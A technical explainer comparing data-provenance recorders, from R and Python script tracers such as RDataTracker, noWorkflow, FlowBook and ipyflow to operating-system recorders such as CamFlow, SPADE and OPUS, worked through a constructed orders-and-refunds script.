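The first line of the new body checks whether the user wants details for `total_paid`. If not, R runs the original code in the `else` part. If the user does want them and the script contains `total <- total_paid(orders)`, `ddg.function` records that the argument `orders` became the parameter `rows`. `ddg.eval` runs the line that sets `paid` and adds the same kinds of nodes and edges as for a top-level statement (one outside any function or control construct). `ddg.return.value` creates a node for the returned value. The `return` itself stays outside the recording calls because, according to a comment in *R/Annotation_rdt.R* from a later version of the tool, evaluating it in the recorder would make R return from the recorder's code instead of from the user's function.

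The tool still has to connect the returned value to the statement that uses it. It keeps a table with the text of each call, the line number, the identifier of the returned value's node, and whether it has already connected that node. It needs the last item to tell calls apart when one line contains `total_paid(orders)` twice, because both calls have the same text and line number.

RDataTracker also rewrites each loop to contain an annotated copy of its body and a plain one, and a counter determines which copy runs in each iteration. This lets a user record only the first ten iterations, or ten starting at the hundredth. For each recorded iteration, the graph contains a start node, the recorded statements and a finish node. For a `for` loop, it also contains the value of the loop variable. If the tool skips some iterations, it adds a node labeled "Details Omitted" so readers can tell the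 record is incomplete.

### Matching arguments to parameters

R's flexible calling rules make it hard to tell which argument goes with which parameter. The function `read.csv`, for example, has parameters named `file`, `header`, `sep` and `dec`, among others. A script can pass arguments by position, by name, or by any shortened name that is still unique. Lerner, Boose and Perez include this call among their examples:

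```r
read.csv("mydata.csv", s=".", d=",", h=F)
```

RDataTracker uses R's `match.call` function to match each argument to its parameter. The tool finds the function and the call on the call stack, R's list of functions currently running, and passes both to `match.call`. This returns the same call with every argument under its full parameter name: `"mydata.csv"` under `file`, `"."` under `sep`, `","` under `dec` and `F` under `header`. If the tool has annotated the function, it then adds a binding node for each argument-parameter pair, such as `orders` and `rows` in the call to `total_paid`.

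This can fail when a script passes one function to another, as R programmers often do with `lapply`, which applies a function to every item of a list. The code in *R/Annotation_rdt.R* then falls back on the call as it appears inside `lapply`, which may not contain the names from the user's script. The tool also annotates only functions that a script assigns to a name, so it doesn't record the steps in a function written directly inside the call to `lapply`. The code includes a comment questioning this behavior ("Is that what we want?").

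### Finding files and plots

The 2018 version recognizes file access by function name. It checks the functions that each statement calls against a list of 22 functions that read files and another of 17 that write them. When it finds a match, it works out which argument contains the file name, checks that the file exists, copies it to the provenance directory and adds a node for it. If a script reads or writes a file with a function that is on neither list, the graph omits that file. In the example, `orders` would then still have a node, but nothing would connect it to `orders.csv`.

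Later versions instead use R's `trace` function, which inserts code into other functions. An early copy of this part of the tool, *IOTrace.R*, lists only nine functions for reading and nine for writing. These are low-level functions that many others depend on. For example, `write.csv` doesn't need an entry because it calls `write.table`, which is on the list. The inserted code records the file name, and the tool adds the node once the whole statement has finished.

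This method also catches files that a script opens inside loops and functions. However, Lerner, Boose and colleagues (2022) explain in *Making Provenance Work for You* that it misses functions that leave the reading or writing to an external library. Neither list in *IOTrace.R* includes `unlink` or `file.rename`, which delete and rename files.

Plots need special handling because a script usually builds them over several statements. The script opens a file with a function such as `pdf`, draws on it, and closes it with `dev.off`. The drawing functions use the file the script opened last, without naming it. RDataTracker treats each of these functions as using the plot so far and producing an updated plot, so a reader can trace the finished file back through every statement that drew on it.

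### Detail levels and snapshots

Users can choose how much to record. The simplest way is to set a detail level, and *R/Annotation_rdt.R* defines four:

| Level | Inside functions and `if` statements | Iterations recorded per loop | Limit per snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None | No snapshots |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 10 KB |
| 2 | Yes | Up to 10 | 100 KB |
| 3 | Yes | All | None |

Users can also set these options separately and turn recording on or off for individual functions. Recording more detail slows the script. One of the two test scripts from Harvard Forest, a research site in Massachusetts, had not finished after several hours at level 3, even without snapshots.

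A snapshot is a saved copy of a value or file at one moment. In these settings, the term covers only values too large to store in the graph file, such as tables. If the limit is 10 KB, the tool saves only the beginning of a larger table. Lerner, Boose and Perez point out that even a few rows can be enough to check the formula for a new column.

RDataTracker now records less by default. RDocumentation, a website with manuals for R packages, describes a version from February 2017 that by default recorded the insides of functions, one iteration of each loop and snapshots of up to 10 KB. The current default corresponds to level 0, with no snapshots. Even at this setting, the record includes single numbers and the dimensions of tables, which would be enough to reveal the "Paid" error described earlier.

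### rdtLite and rdt

RDataTracker now comes as two packages. rdtLite, the simpler one, records only top-level statements. rdt is a research tool that can also record what happens inside functions, loops and `if` statements, using the annotated code described above. In both, `prov.run("script.R")` starts the trace.

Lerner and colleagues limited rdtLite in this way because finer recording seemed too slow. A script written as a long series of simple statements still gets a detailed graph. But if a script puts all its work into one function and calls it on the last line, the graph shows that call as a single node, with the files it read and wrote but none of the variables inside. R's `source` function, which runs a second script, causes a similar problem. According to a guide to rdtLite on CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, the second script appears as one statement unless the user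 replaces `source` with `prov.source`.

R programmers often use pipes, which pass the result of one function straight to the next within a statement, but rdtLite records only the final result. They also often refer to a table's columns by name alone, and rdtLite can treat such a name as a variable. In `subset(allCars.df, cyl == 6)`, `cyl` is a column of the table `allCars.df`, but rdtLite has no general way of determining that. If the script also had an unrelated variable named `cyl`, the graph could presumably contain a false link.

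Neither package appears to have had a new release since 2022. CRAN published rdtLite 1.4 on August 8 of that year and still listed it in August 2026, so it still installs in the normal way. R Observatory's *rdtLite* (2022), a page that tracks the package's status, shows that it passed 12 of CRAN's 14 automatic checks without comment in March 2026. The other two produced a minor note about an unused dependency.

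rdt is available only from the code-sharing site GitHub. Boose, Lerner and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end-provenance/rdt*, give its version as 3.3. rdt copies 19 of its recording functions into R's global environment, where the script's own variables also live. A comment in the source file *R/API_rdt.R* describes this as a workaround that "would not be allowed by CRAN". It also makes the recorder easier to break. If a script deletes everything in the global environment, including hidden names, the annotated code can no longer find the functions it needs.

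### Comparison with noWorkflow 2

Like noWorkflow 2, RDataTracker uses the unmodified standard interpreter and can rewrite code before running it, but it rewrites much less. It runs simple top-level statements unchanged, one at a time, and inserts calls only inside functions and control constructs. For a line with several operations, it therefore records one statement with its inputs and final result, whereas noWorkflow 2 records several linked values. RDataTracker also avoids much of the trouble that noWorkflow has with lists that have several names, because changing a list in R through one name normally leaves the others as they were. One new node per assignment is therefore usually enough. noWorkflow saves a copy of a file before and after the script uses it, while RDataTracker copies an output file only after the statement that wrote it has finished. In 2022, Lerner and colleagues were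 working on converting noWorkflow's records to their own JSON format so that the same viewing and debugging tools could read both.

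## How fine can the record be?

Both RDataTracker and noWorkflow 2 lose detail when a script works on whole tables at once. Suppose each order in `orders.csv` also has a region, and the agent uses pandas, a popular Python library for tables:

```python
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
paid = orders[orders["status"] == "paid"]
totals = paid.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The last line is a group-by that adds up the amounts of the paid orders in each region. If the orders for 100 and 60 came from the north and the order for 80 came from the south, `totals` contains 160 for the north and 80 for the south. A statement-level trace would record that `totals` derives from `paid`, but not which orders make up the 160.

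noWorkflow 2 would split the line into several evaluations, but each would still cover a whole table or column, because pandas does much of the grouping and adding in compiled code. If the agent had written the same calculation as a Python loop over the rows, noWorkflow 2 could have recorded each addition separately. The detail in a trace therefore depends on the author's coding style as well as on the recorder.

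Programmers call an operation on a whole column or table vectorized. Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026) observe in *FlowBook* that most data transformations in practice work on full columns. A short script can filter, join and summarize a large table in a few vectorized calls, so a statement-level trace of the script has only a few steps.

A recorder can still get more information about a vectorized call by comparing the data before and after it, applying rules about what the function does, or attaching to each value a record that stays with it during the call. The tools below use these methods at different levels of granularity.

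### Notebook cells and table columns

A notebook is a document that combines pieces of code, called cells, with their output. Users can run the cells in any order, and variables keep their values between runs, so a notebook can show results that running its code from top to bottom would never give. In an example from Freund and colleagues, one cell loads air-quality readings, a second computes their mean, a third multiplies them by a calibration factor of 1.8, and a fourth plots them. If the scientist changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the third cell, it multiplies the already adjusted readings again, and the new plot is wrong even though it looks normal.

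FlowBook, an add-on for Python notebooks, detects such problems by recording which locations each cell reads and writes. A location is either a top-level variable or one column of a DataFrame, the pandas type for tables. Two cells that use different columns of a table therefore don't conflict. A list, dictionary or NumPy array counts as a single location, so two cells that use different parts of one array still conflict.

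Before running a cell, FlowBook makes a checkpoint, a snapshot of the notebook's variables. Afterwards it compares the variables with the checkpoint to find out what the cell changed. This also reveals changes that a library made in compiled code. Reading leaves no such difference behind, so FlowBook treats access to a variable as a read of everything reachable from it. It then checks four rules:

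- The cell does not read and write the same location, unless it writes the location first.
- Cells above it wrote every location that it reads.
- No cell below it wrote a location that it reads.
- It does not overwrite a location that a cell above it read.

The calibration cell breaks the first and last rules, because it changes the readings in place and the cell above it used them to compute the mean. FlowBook rejects the run and restores the variables from the checkpoint. The scientist can fix the problem by writing the adjusted readings to a new column.

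Freund and colleagues tested FlowBook on 61 popular notebooks (999 cells) from competitions on the machine-learning site Kaggle. It flagged 203 cells in 48 of the notebooks. When they reran the flagged cells and related ones, 126 (62 percent) changed visible output, 43 changed only variables, 23 rewrote the same values, and 11 (5 percent) were false alarms. An AI agent guided by FlowBook's reports then repaired all 203 cells, and the repaired notebooks gave the same output as the originals.

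FlowBook added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell, and less than a second for 99 percent of cells. Most of this time goes into the checkpoints, so the overhead depends on how much data is in memory, not on how long the cell runs. Reruns were sometimes slower, especially in a notebook with a 4.3 GB matrix.

FlowBook records little about data flow inside a cell. If a cell reads five columns and writes three, FlowBook doesn't record which of the five affected which of the three. This is the same n-by-m problem that operating-system graphs have, on a smaller scale. A script that an agent runs with a single command would be like one large cell, so FlowBook is better suited to agents that work in notebooks.

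ipyflow, another notebook tool, finds the earlier code that a result depends on. Shankar, Macke and colleagues (2022), in *Bolt-on, Compact, and Rapid Program Slicing for Notebooks*, explain its method. Like noWorkflow 2, ipyflow rewrites the abstract syntax tree. For example, it turns `x = f()[g()]` into roughly this:

```python
x = resolve(f())[resolve(g())]
```

The added `resolve` calls identify the data that `f` and `g` returned. ipyflow can track single list items, so it doesn't link a change to `lst[3]` to a result computed from `lst[2]`. FlowBook would treat both items as the same location.

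Shankar and colleagues found that tracing every bytecode instruction would slow notebooks by a factor of 100 or more. ipyflow avoids most of this slowdown by tracing each statement only the first time it runs and switching tracing off inside libraries. It guesses what a library call did from the return value, treating the existing data as unchanged if the call returned a value and the object as changed if it returned nothing. This works for the pandas method `dropna`, which removes missing values. By default, `dropna` returns a new table, but with `inplace=True` it changes the existing one and returns nothing. Developers can add exceptions by hand, and ipyflow has one for `list.append`, which noWorkflow 2 has no rule for.

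On 374 recorded notebook sessions, ipyflow's slices were on average 66 percent smaller than those of a tool that analyzed the code without running it. They still reproduced the printed output of the last statement in every session. In a separate test on 71 deep-learning tutorials, the median session took about 2.6 times as long with ipyflow as normal, but among sessions of at least ten seconds, the median session took 1.02 times as long.

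Tracing only the first iteration of a loop can miss links. If a loop calls `x[0]()`, then `x[1]()` and so on, ipyflow records only the dependency on `x[0]`. The slice for a later result that needs only `x[1]` could then be incomplete, although Shankar and colleagues never saw this in their tests. For the group-by, ipyflow's rule for library calls produces only the same link from `paid` to `totals` as a statement-level trace.

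### Rows and values in tables

To find the orders behind the 160, a recorder has to follow rows or single values. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that records how each value in a pandas table came about. The user adds two lines to the script to create a tracker and register the tables. The tracker then compares the tables before and after each operation to infer what happened. Fewer rows suggest that the script kept only some of them, while new values in a table of the same size suggest a transformation. For each kind of change, a template specifies which derivations to record. If a script uses an `Age` column to label each person "young" or "adult", for example, every label derives from the age in the same row.

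Chapman and colleagues also define a template for group-by operations. Applied to the orders, it would link the 160 to the amounts 100 and 60, and the label "north" to the region entries in the same two rows. But the recorder has to know which rows went into each group, and comparing the tables doesn't directly show this. A pandas group-by typically returns a shorter table, which could look like a selection of rows under the tracker's rules. Their tests didn't include a group-by, so it is unclear whether the prototype would handle this one correctly.

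Even a perfect record of a group-by has limited use for tracing later results. If a script divides each order by its region's total, every result depends on all the orders in that region. If there is only one group, every result depends on every row. These links are correct, but they don't help a reader narrow down the source of an error. Chapman and colleagues call this effect a provenance bottleneck.

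The tracker can also record too few links or too many. A common preprocessing step rescales a column so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Each new value also depends on the column's minimum and maximum, but the tracker links it only to the old value in the same row. When a script fills in missing values, the tracker links every value in the new column to every value in the old one, even if the script only replaced the gaps with zeros. With functions that users write themselves, the tracker can find the values that changed but has to assume that all inputs contributed.

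Chapman and colleagues measured the cost on three preparation scripts for well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Input rows | Time to record | Size of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 20 MB |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 1.4 s | 71 MB |
| Census | 32,561 | 28 s | 1.04 GB |

The tracking overhead for the Census script came largely from one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with a separate yes-or-no column for each category. That step added 90 columns, or about 2.9 million values, and the tracker recorded each value separately.

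Joins, which combine matching rows from two tables, are also slow to reconstruct from outside. In early tests, searching the input tables for the sources of one output row took 0.07 seconds. At that rate, a join with 390,000 output rows would take more than seven hours. Chapman and colleagues sped this up by hashing each row and matching the hashes. Storage remained a problem. In one test, joining two files totaling 466 MB produced a record of about 1 GB.

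Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, found that matching hashes was still slow for large tables. Their tool instead labels the rows before a join and reads the labels from the result. For filters, it can use the row numbers pandas already keeps.

To save memory, Belhajjame and colleagues store links between rows and, for each operation, a short note about the columns. Suppose a table with four columns gains two new ones, computed from the first and third. The note for this step is `101011`. The first four digits mark which of the original columns the step used, and the last two mark the new columns. The note and the row links together identify the values each new value came from, without a stored link for every value. Memory use grows with the number of row links. A join needs one combined entry for each output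 row.

Row links are not always enough to recompute a value. If a script replaces a missing age with the average age, the row links lead only to the row with the gap, but the average depends on the whole column. Belhajjame and colleagues call such operations contextual and keep a copy of the full input table for them. The linked rows are enough for other operations, which they call localized. Their list of supported operations includes filters, joins and added columns but doesn't explicitly include group-bys.

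Scripts often pass data from one library to another, where a recorder built for pandas can't follow it. Zhao (2025), in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations*, proposes describing each library function with tags that specify how its outputs can depend on its inputs. One tag would cover functions that keep or drop whole rows, and another would cover operations, such as group-bys, in which some values determine what happens to the rest. A recorder could then determine what kinds of links a call can create without looking inside it. Zhao presents this as a plan, and people would initially have to write the tags.

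The plan also distinguishes direct from indirect influence, which helps with the `status` column in `summary.py`. An input directly influences an output if every change to the input would change the output, and indirectly influences it if only some changes would. The status of the unpaid order indirectly influences the total, because changing it to "paid" would add the order's amount but changing it to "canceled" would not change the total.

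### Array elements

Scientific scripts often store numbers in NumPy arrays, which have no named columns. Zhao and Krishnan (2025), in *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy*, built a prototype that attaches a list of sources to every element of an array. Their example is a script that looks for bright spots in an image. It smooths the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbors, then selects the pixels above 0.5. A user may want to know which original pixels caused a particular spot.

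Each element starts with a list of sources that contains only its own position. When NumPy changes a single element, such as by reversing its sign, the result keeps the same list. When NumPy combines two elements, the result gets both lists. The lists move with the elements through NumPy's own loops, so the prototype can record what happens inside a vectorized call. Zhao and Krishnan had to adapt only two basic operations to cover NumPy's functions, one for a single element and one for a pair.

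They tested the prototype on arrays of up to 100 million elements. Operations that handle each element separately took up to 5 times as long as normal. Operations that combine many elements, such as a sum along one side of an array, took up to 44 times as long, because the prototype has to collect the sources of every element that goes into each result. At the largest size, the recording added less than 50 seconds. A first version written in Python was slower by a factor of up to 275 for operations on separate elements and 34,000 for sums.

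Each source takes 12 bytes, four for the array's number and four for each of the two coordinates. An array of 100 million elements therefore needs at least 1.2 GB for the sources alone, and more if any element has more than one.

The lists contain sources but not the calculation, so the sum and the product of two elements would have identical lists. The script also has to convert its arrays to a special data type first, and the prototype doesn't yet follow data into pandas or other libraries. Zhao and Krishnan note that for a function a recorder can't look inside, the simplest assumption is that every input contributed to every output. Under that assumption, the call is again a single opaque step.

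### Single arithmetic operations

CompProv, built by Abramyan and colleagues, also records the calculation. It is a library for Java, not Python or R. The programmer wraps each number in an object that stores its name and origin, and each operation on wrapped numbers, such as addition, adds a node to a graph. The graph contains the inputs, the intermediate values and the order of the operations. Anyone with CompProv installed can rerun the calculation from the graph, or try different inputs, without the original program.

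In one test, Abramyan and colleagues reconstructed the published calibration of a gauge block, a precisely made block that serves as a standard of length. The publication lacked seven of the thirteen inputs they needed, so they had to estimate or assume them. They chose the value of one so that the result would match the published length, so the match does not confirm the calibration. But the record can identify that input as an assumption, which a reader could not tell from the final number alone.

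Recording at this level of detail takes a lot of time and storage, even for small calculations. Abramyan and colleagues measured both on a program that estimates π from random points. With full recording, the program took a median of 10.44 times as long as normal, and the graph grew by about 6.2 MB per 1,000 operations.

CompProv reduces the overhead with a method called folding, which records one iteration of a loop in full and only the inputs and outputs of the others. A reader can recompute the details of another iteration from its inputs if the calculation is deterministic. RDataTracker also limits how many iterations it records in detail, but doesn't offer this way of recovering the rest. With folding, the π program took 5.84 times as long as normal. A program with heavier calculations took 2.13 times as long, because recording was a smaller part of the work. Folded graphs still needed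 2.2 to 2.5 MB per 1,000 operations and reached about 550 MB after 250,000 iterations.

CompProv records only operations on wrapped numbers, so an ordinary `if` that chooses between two formulas would presumably not appear in the graph. The π program avoids this by using rounding instead of an `if` to decide whether a point lies inside the circle. Programmers also have to write their calculations with CompProv's objects, so CompProv can't record an unmodified script.

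Abramyan and colleagues also describe PROLIT, a 2025 system for pandas scripts that lets users choose among four levels of detail, from a rough outline to links between single values. Before a script runs, PROLIT uses a language model to divide it into steps and annotate them.

### Source columns without running the script

Sometimes a reader only needs to know which columns a script used. If a bank trains a model to assess loan applications, for example, an auditor may want to check whether the model learned from the applicants' ages. *Vamsa* (Namaki, Floratou and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that analyzes a data-science script, without running it, to find the columns from which a model's features and labels came. Features are the inputs the model uses to make predictions, and labels are the correct answers it learns from.

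This adds nothing to the script's running time, and a user can do it before the script reads any data. But some choices depend on the data. A script may drop every column with too many missing values, for example, and you can't tell from the code alone which columns remain. Freund and colleagues also point out that tools of this kind can't follow every dependency through library code. Vamsa doesn't run the script, so it has no values either and could not show that a misspelled "Paid" had selected zero rows.

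The costs in the table come from different programs and computers, so they are only a rough guide to how the tools compare.

| Unit | Tool | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook cell, with variables and table columns | FlowBook | Which cells read or changed this column? | Median of 26 ms per cell |
| Statement, variable or list item | ipyflow | Which earlier code does this result depend on? | Median of about 2.6 times the normal running time, or 1.02 times for sessions of at least 10 s |
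| Table row, with notes on columns | Tool by Belhajjame and colleagues | Which input rows led to this row? | Memory grows with the number of row links |
| Table value | Tracker by Chapman and colleagues | Which input values led to this value? | 1.4 to 28 s and 20 MB to 1.04 GB per script |
| Array element | Prototype by Zhao and Krishnan | Which array elements led to this one? | Up to 5 times the normal running time, or 44 times for sums; 12 bytes per source |
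| Arithmetic operation | CompProv | How exactly did the program compute this number? | Median of 2.13 to 10.44 times the normal running time; 2.2 to 6.2 MB per 1,000 operations |
| Source column, without a run | Vamsa | Which columns did this model learn from? | No added running time |

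## What does a script trace show that an operating-system graph misses, and the reverse?

The following example is constructed, and so are the two records of it. An agent has to find the total value of a shop's orders and the amount left after refunds. It writes this script and runs it:

```python
import csv, os, subprocess                                  # line 1
orders = list(csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")))           # line 2
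refunds = list(csv.DictReader(open("refunds.csv")))         # line 3
total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in orders)         # line 4
net = total - sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in refunds)  # line 5
with open("total.txt", "w") as f:                           # line 6
    f.write(str(total))                                     # line 7
with open("net.txt", "w") as f:                             # line 8
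    f.write(str(net))                                       # line 9
subprocess.run(["gzip", "net.txt"])                         # line 10
os.remove("orders.csv")                                     # line 11
```

`orders.csv` has three rows, with amounts of 100, 80 and 60, and `refunds.csv` has two, with amounts of 20 and 10. The script therefore writes 240.0 to `total.txt` and 210.0 to `net.txt`. Line 10 starts gzip, a separate program that by default writes a compressed copy of a file, here `net.txt.gz`, and deletes the original. Line 11 deletes `orders.csv`. Apart from the script, only `refunds.csv`, `total.txt` and `net.txt.gz` remain in the folder.

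### The operating-system graph

A recorder at the operating-system level would capture roughly these events:

1. A Python process starts. It opens the interpreter's libraries, modules such as `csv`, and the script itself.
2. The process reads `orders.csv`.
3. It reads `refunds.csv`.
4. It writes `total.txt`.
5. It writes `net.txt`.
6. It starts a gzip process, which opens its own libraries, reads `net.txt`, writes `net.txt.gz` and deletes `net.txt`.
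7. The Python process deletes `orders.csv`.

The Python process reads two data files and then writes two, so the graph contains four possible derivations. `total.txt` does derive from `orders.csv`, and `net.txt` derives from both inputs, but `total.txt` does not derive from `refunds.csv`. The graph also links every output to the library files from step 1. gzip reads one data file and writes one, so its output clearly derives from that input.

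Timestamps can remove some false links, because a process can't use data before it has read it. If the script had finished writing `total.txt` before it opened `refunds.csv`, the order of events would rule out the false link. CamFlow, a recorder for Linux, uses this order by adding a new version of a process to the graph each time the process takes in data (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*). A file then depends only on what the process had read by the time it wrote the file. In the example, however, the process has already read both inputs when it writes `total.txt`, so the false link remains. At this level, Pasquier and colleagues write, "every output will depend on all inputs read so far". Many scripts have this problem because they load all their data first.

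*ProTracer* (2016) mentions another way to remove false links, which is to divide a run into units and link each output only to earlier inputs in the same unit. This wouldn't help here if a unit is a continuous stretch of the run, because the script reads `refunds.csv` after reading `orders.csv` and before writing `total.txt`. Any unit that includes those other two steps also includes the read of `refunds.csv`.

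Newer recorders built for agents also treat a process as one unit. *Agent-Warden* (2026) presents a recorder that uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. The recorder covers every process an agent starts, but it keeps only a yes-or-no mark of influence for each process or file. All threads of a process share the same mark, so it can't separate the sources of `total.txt` from those of `net.txt`.

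*Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues) describes a case from Iowa State University, where researchers had run about 400 experiments on 60 specimens to study how cracks heat up under vibration and had stored the logs in XML files. A Python script plotted heating against crack length. The script read every XML file to decide which ones to use, so PASS, an operating-system recorder, linked each plot to all of them. A separate set of Python wrappers recorded which XML documents the script had used, but not which files those documents came from.

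### The script trace

For the constructed example, noWorkflow 2 could supply a record like this, again in simplified form:

| Line | Result | Value | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `orders` | 3 rows | `orders.csv` |
| 3 | `refunds` | 2 rows | `refunds.csv` |
| 4 | `total` | 240.0 | `orders` |
| 5 | `net` | 210.0 | `total`, `refunds` |
| 7 | `total.txt` | "240.0" | `total` |
| 9 | `net.txt` | "210.0" | `net` |
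| 10 | Call to `subprocess.run` | Exit code 0 | The texts "gzip" and "net.txt" |
| 11 | Call to `os.remove` | `None` | The text "orders.csv" |

The trace has no path from `refunds.csv` to `total.txt`, so the false link is gone. It also contains the line and the value that produced each file the script wrote.

Linking a value to a file takes some extra work. In Pimentel's database design, each file access belongs to the activation that opened the file, here a call to `open`. To find what was written to `total.txt`, a reader or a query has to go from that call to `f`, then to `f.write(str(total))` on line 7.

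The wrappers from the Iowa case would not have tracked data through the subtraction on line 5. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues found that the wrappers recorded function calls but lost the links across Python's built-in operators, so `net` would have no connection to either input file. The researchers concluded that a complete solution would require modifying the Python interpreter. noWorkflow 2 can record the subtraction with the standard interpreter because it rewrites the script's syntax tree.

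The trace contains much less about the last two lines of the script. `subprocess.run` returns an object with the command and gzip's exit code, and noWorkflow can save a text version of that object. But noWorkflow records nothing that happens inside gzip, so the trace doesn't mention `net.txt.gz` and still lists `net.txt` as an output, although that file no longer exists. If the agent had used Python's `gzip` module, which calls the built-in `open`, noWorkflow should have recorded the compressed file too.

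noWorkflow records the deletion of `orders.csv` only as a function call, because it tracks file accesses by replacing the functions that open files, and `os.remove` deletes a file without opening it. A reader who recognizes the function can work out what happened, but a program that reads noWorkflow's list of file accesses would find only that the script read `orders.csv` on line 2. Calls to `os.rename` are also missing from that list, as usually are calls to `shutil.move`, which renames the file if it can. `shutil.copyfile` calls `open` for both the original and the copy, so noWorkflow should record both accesses.

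### Comparing the two records

The table extends the comparison beyond the example. It assumes that both recorders work as intended.

| Event | Script trace | Operating-system graph |
|---|---|---|
| The script computes a value | The value, its line and its sources | Nothing |
| The script takes one branch of an `if` statement | The statements that ran | Nothing, unless the branches make different system calls |
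| The script starts another program | The call, its arguments and what it returned | The new process and the files it used |
| Native (compiled) code does a calculation | One call, with its arguments and result | Nothing |
| Native code opens a file | Often only the call that led to it | The file |
| The script deletes or renames a file | A call to a function such as `os.remove` | The deletion or renaming |
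| The script uses the network | The function it called and what it returned | The connection or the individual packets |
| Part of the work runs in another language | The call that started it | The same kind of record as for Python |

*Provenance Integration Requires Reconciliation*, by Angelino, Braun and colleagues, compares PASS with StarFlow, a provenance tool for Python, on a program that branches on its input to run one of two long analyses and writes the result to `dat.out`. The PASS graph connects `dat.out` to the input file, the program file, the interpreter and a statistics library, but it doesn't show which analysis ran.

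The program file also contains a function that the program never calls. If someone edits this function, PASS records a change to the program file, so `dat.out` appears out of date. StarFlow tracks individual functions, so it correctly treats `dat.out` as current. However, StarFlow doesn't track outside libraries. If someone changes the statistics library, PASS records the change, but StarFlow wrongly treats `dat.out` as current.

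The Iowa researchers had a similar problem when an upgrade of their Python libraries introduced a bug into one routine. PASS could identify the results that came from the new library, and the Python wrappers could identify the results that had used the routine, but neither alone could identify the results that met both conditions. noWorkflow 2 stores both the calls and the versions of Python modules, though it may still miss a change in a compiled library that one of those modules loads.

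noWorkflow also misses files that compiled code opens, as Python's `sqlite3` module does with databases. If the orders were in a database named `orders.db`, noWorkflow could record the calls and the rows they returned, but its list of file accesses wouldn't include `orders.db`. An operating-system recorder would capture the access to the file, but not which rows the script asked for.

Memory-mapped files are harder for operating-system recorders to track because a program can change them by writing to memory, without a system call for each change. Pasquier and colleagues explain that CamFlow therefore treats any data entering or leaving the process as also entering or leaving the shared memory, which can add false links to the graph. A script trace could record the actual change, such as an assignment to one element of a memory-mapped NumPy array.

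CamFlow adds a node for each network packet. It identifies the packet by details such as the addresses, ports and sequence number, so an analyst can usually match the records of the sending and receiving computers. It can also save the packet's contents, but these are often encrypted. *AgentSight* (2025) presents a monitor for agents that uses eBPF to intercept encrypted traffic where the text is readable, and combines this with a record of system calls. A script trace may already contain the readable reply as a download function's return value.

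In their 2017 noWorkflow demonstration paper, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues count language independence among the main benefits of operating-system recorders. This matters whenever an agent's Python script runs a shell command or an R script. Even a second Python script would go unrecorded by noWorkflow if the first one started it with `python` instead of `now run`.

Operating-system recorders also cover what happens between runs. Suppose the script gives different results on Monday and Wednesday because a colleague changed `refunds.csv` on Tuesday. noWorkflow saves the contents of input files, so comparing the two runs would show that the file had changed. But noWorkflow wasn't running on Tuesday, so it couldn't identify the program that changed the file. An operating-system recorder could, if it was running on the computer where the change was made.

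### How operating-system recorders differ

Operating-system recorders don't all capture the same events. *ProvMark* (Chan, Cheney and colleagues, 2019) tested three on Linux. In those tests, SPADE got its information from the Linux audit system. OPUS intercepts calls to the C library, through which most programs make system calls. CamFlow uses the kernel's security checks.

The paper's tool, also named ProvMark, isolates what a recorder captures for a single system call. It runs two small C programs that are identical except that only one makes the call. It records each program several times and discards details that vary from run to run, such as timestamps. It then subtracts the graph without the call from the graph with it, which also removes the large amount of material produced by starting and ending a process.

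The results cover 44 system calls, and all three recorders captured 20 of them. A few of the gaps are due to ProvMark, which can't isolate calls that end a process. Most are due to the recorders or their default settings. OPUS, for instance, didn't record reads and writes by default, so for the orders script it would record that Python opened the four data files, but not that it read or wrote them.

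Even when all three recorders captured an action, they represented it differently. Chan and colleagues use the renaming of a file as their main example:

- SPADE creates one node for the old name and one for the new name, and connects them to each other and to the process.
- OPUS creates about a dozen nodes, including one for the call itself.
- CamFlow adds the new path to the existing file, and the old path doesn't appear in the result.

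A query written for one recorder could therefore fail on another. The W3C's PROV standard doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify how to represent what an operating system does. Chan and colleagues had to rely on each recorder's developers to judge whether its graphs were correct.

OPUS, SPADE and CamFlow all recorded the deletion of a file, which noWorkflow records only as a function call. When an ordinary user tried to replace the system's password file by renaming another file, only OPUS recorded the failed attempt. If `os.remove` failed in the orders script, Python would raise an exception, and noWorkflow 2's rewritten code includes a step for recording exceptions. A script trace could therefore contain an attempted deletion that is missing from some operating-system graphs.

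In another result, SPADE left processes started with the system call `vfork` unconnected to their parents. `vfork` pauses the parent while the child starts, and the Linux audit system reports each call when it ends, so SPADE received reports of the child's actions before the report of the call that created it. Python's `subprocess` module normally uses `vfork` on Linux, so SPADE's graph might show gzip as a process with no parent. The graph would still connect Python and gzip through `net.txt`, which Python wrote and gzip read.

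These results are for versions from 2019 or earlier, and for single calls in simple programs. The developers fixed some of the faults that ProvMark revealed, so current versions may behave differently.

### Joining the two records

Each record of the orders script contains information the other lacks. The script trace leads from the two input files to `net.txt`, and the operating-system graph leads from `net.txt` to `net.txt.gz`. Joining them at `net.txt` gives the full history of the compressed file, without the false link to `total.txt`. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues joined their two records in the Iowa case the same way, and could then trace each plot to the right XML documents and to the files that contained them.

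File names are enough to join the records here because the script uses each name for only one file. In general, names are unreliable. Many text editors save a document by writing a temporary file and then replacing the old file with it. Angelino and colleagues found that PASS recorded these steps but not that the new file was a later version of the old one. Connecting every pair of files with the same name would also be wrong, because someone who saves two unrelated notes as `tmp` probably doesn't regard the second as a new version of the first.

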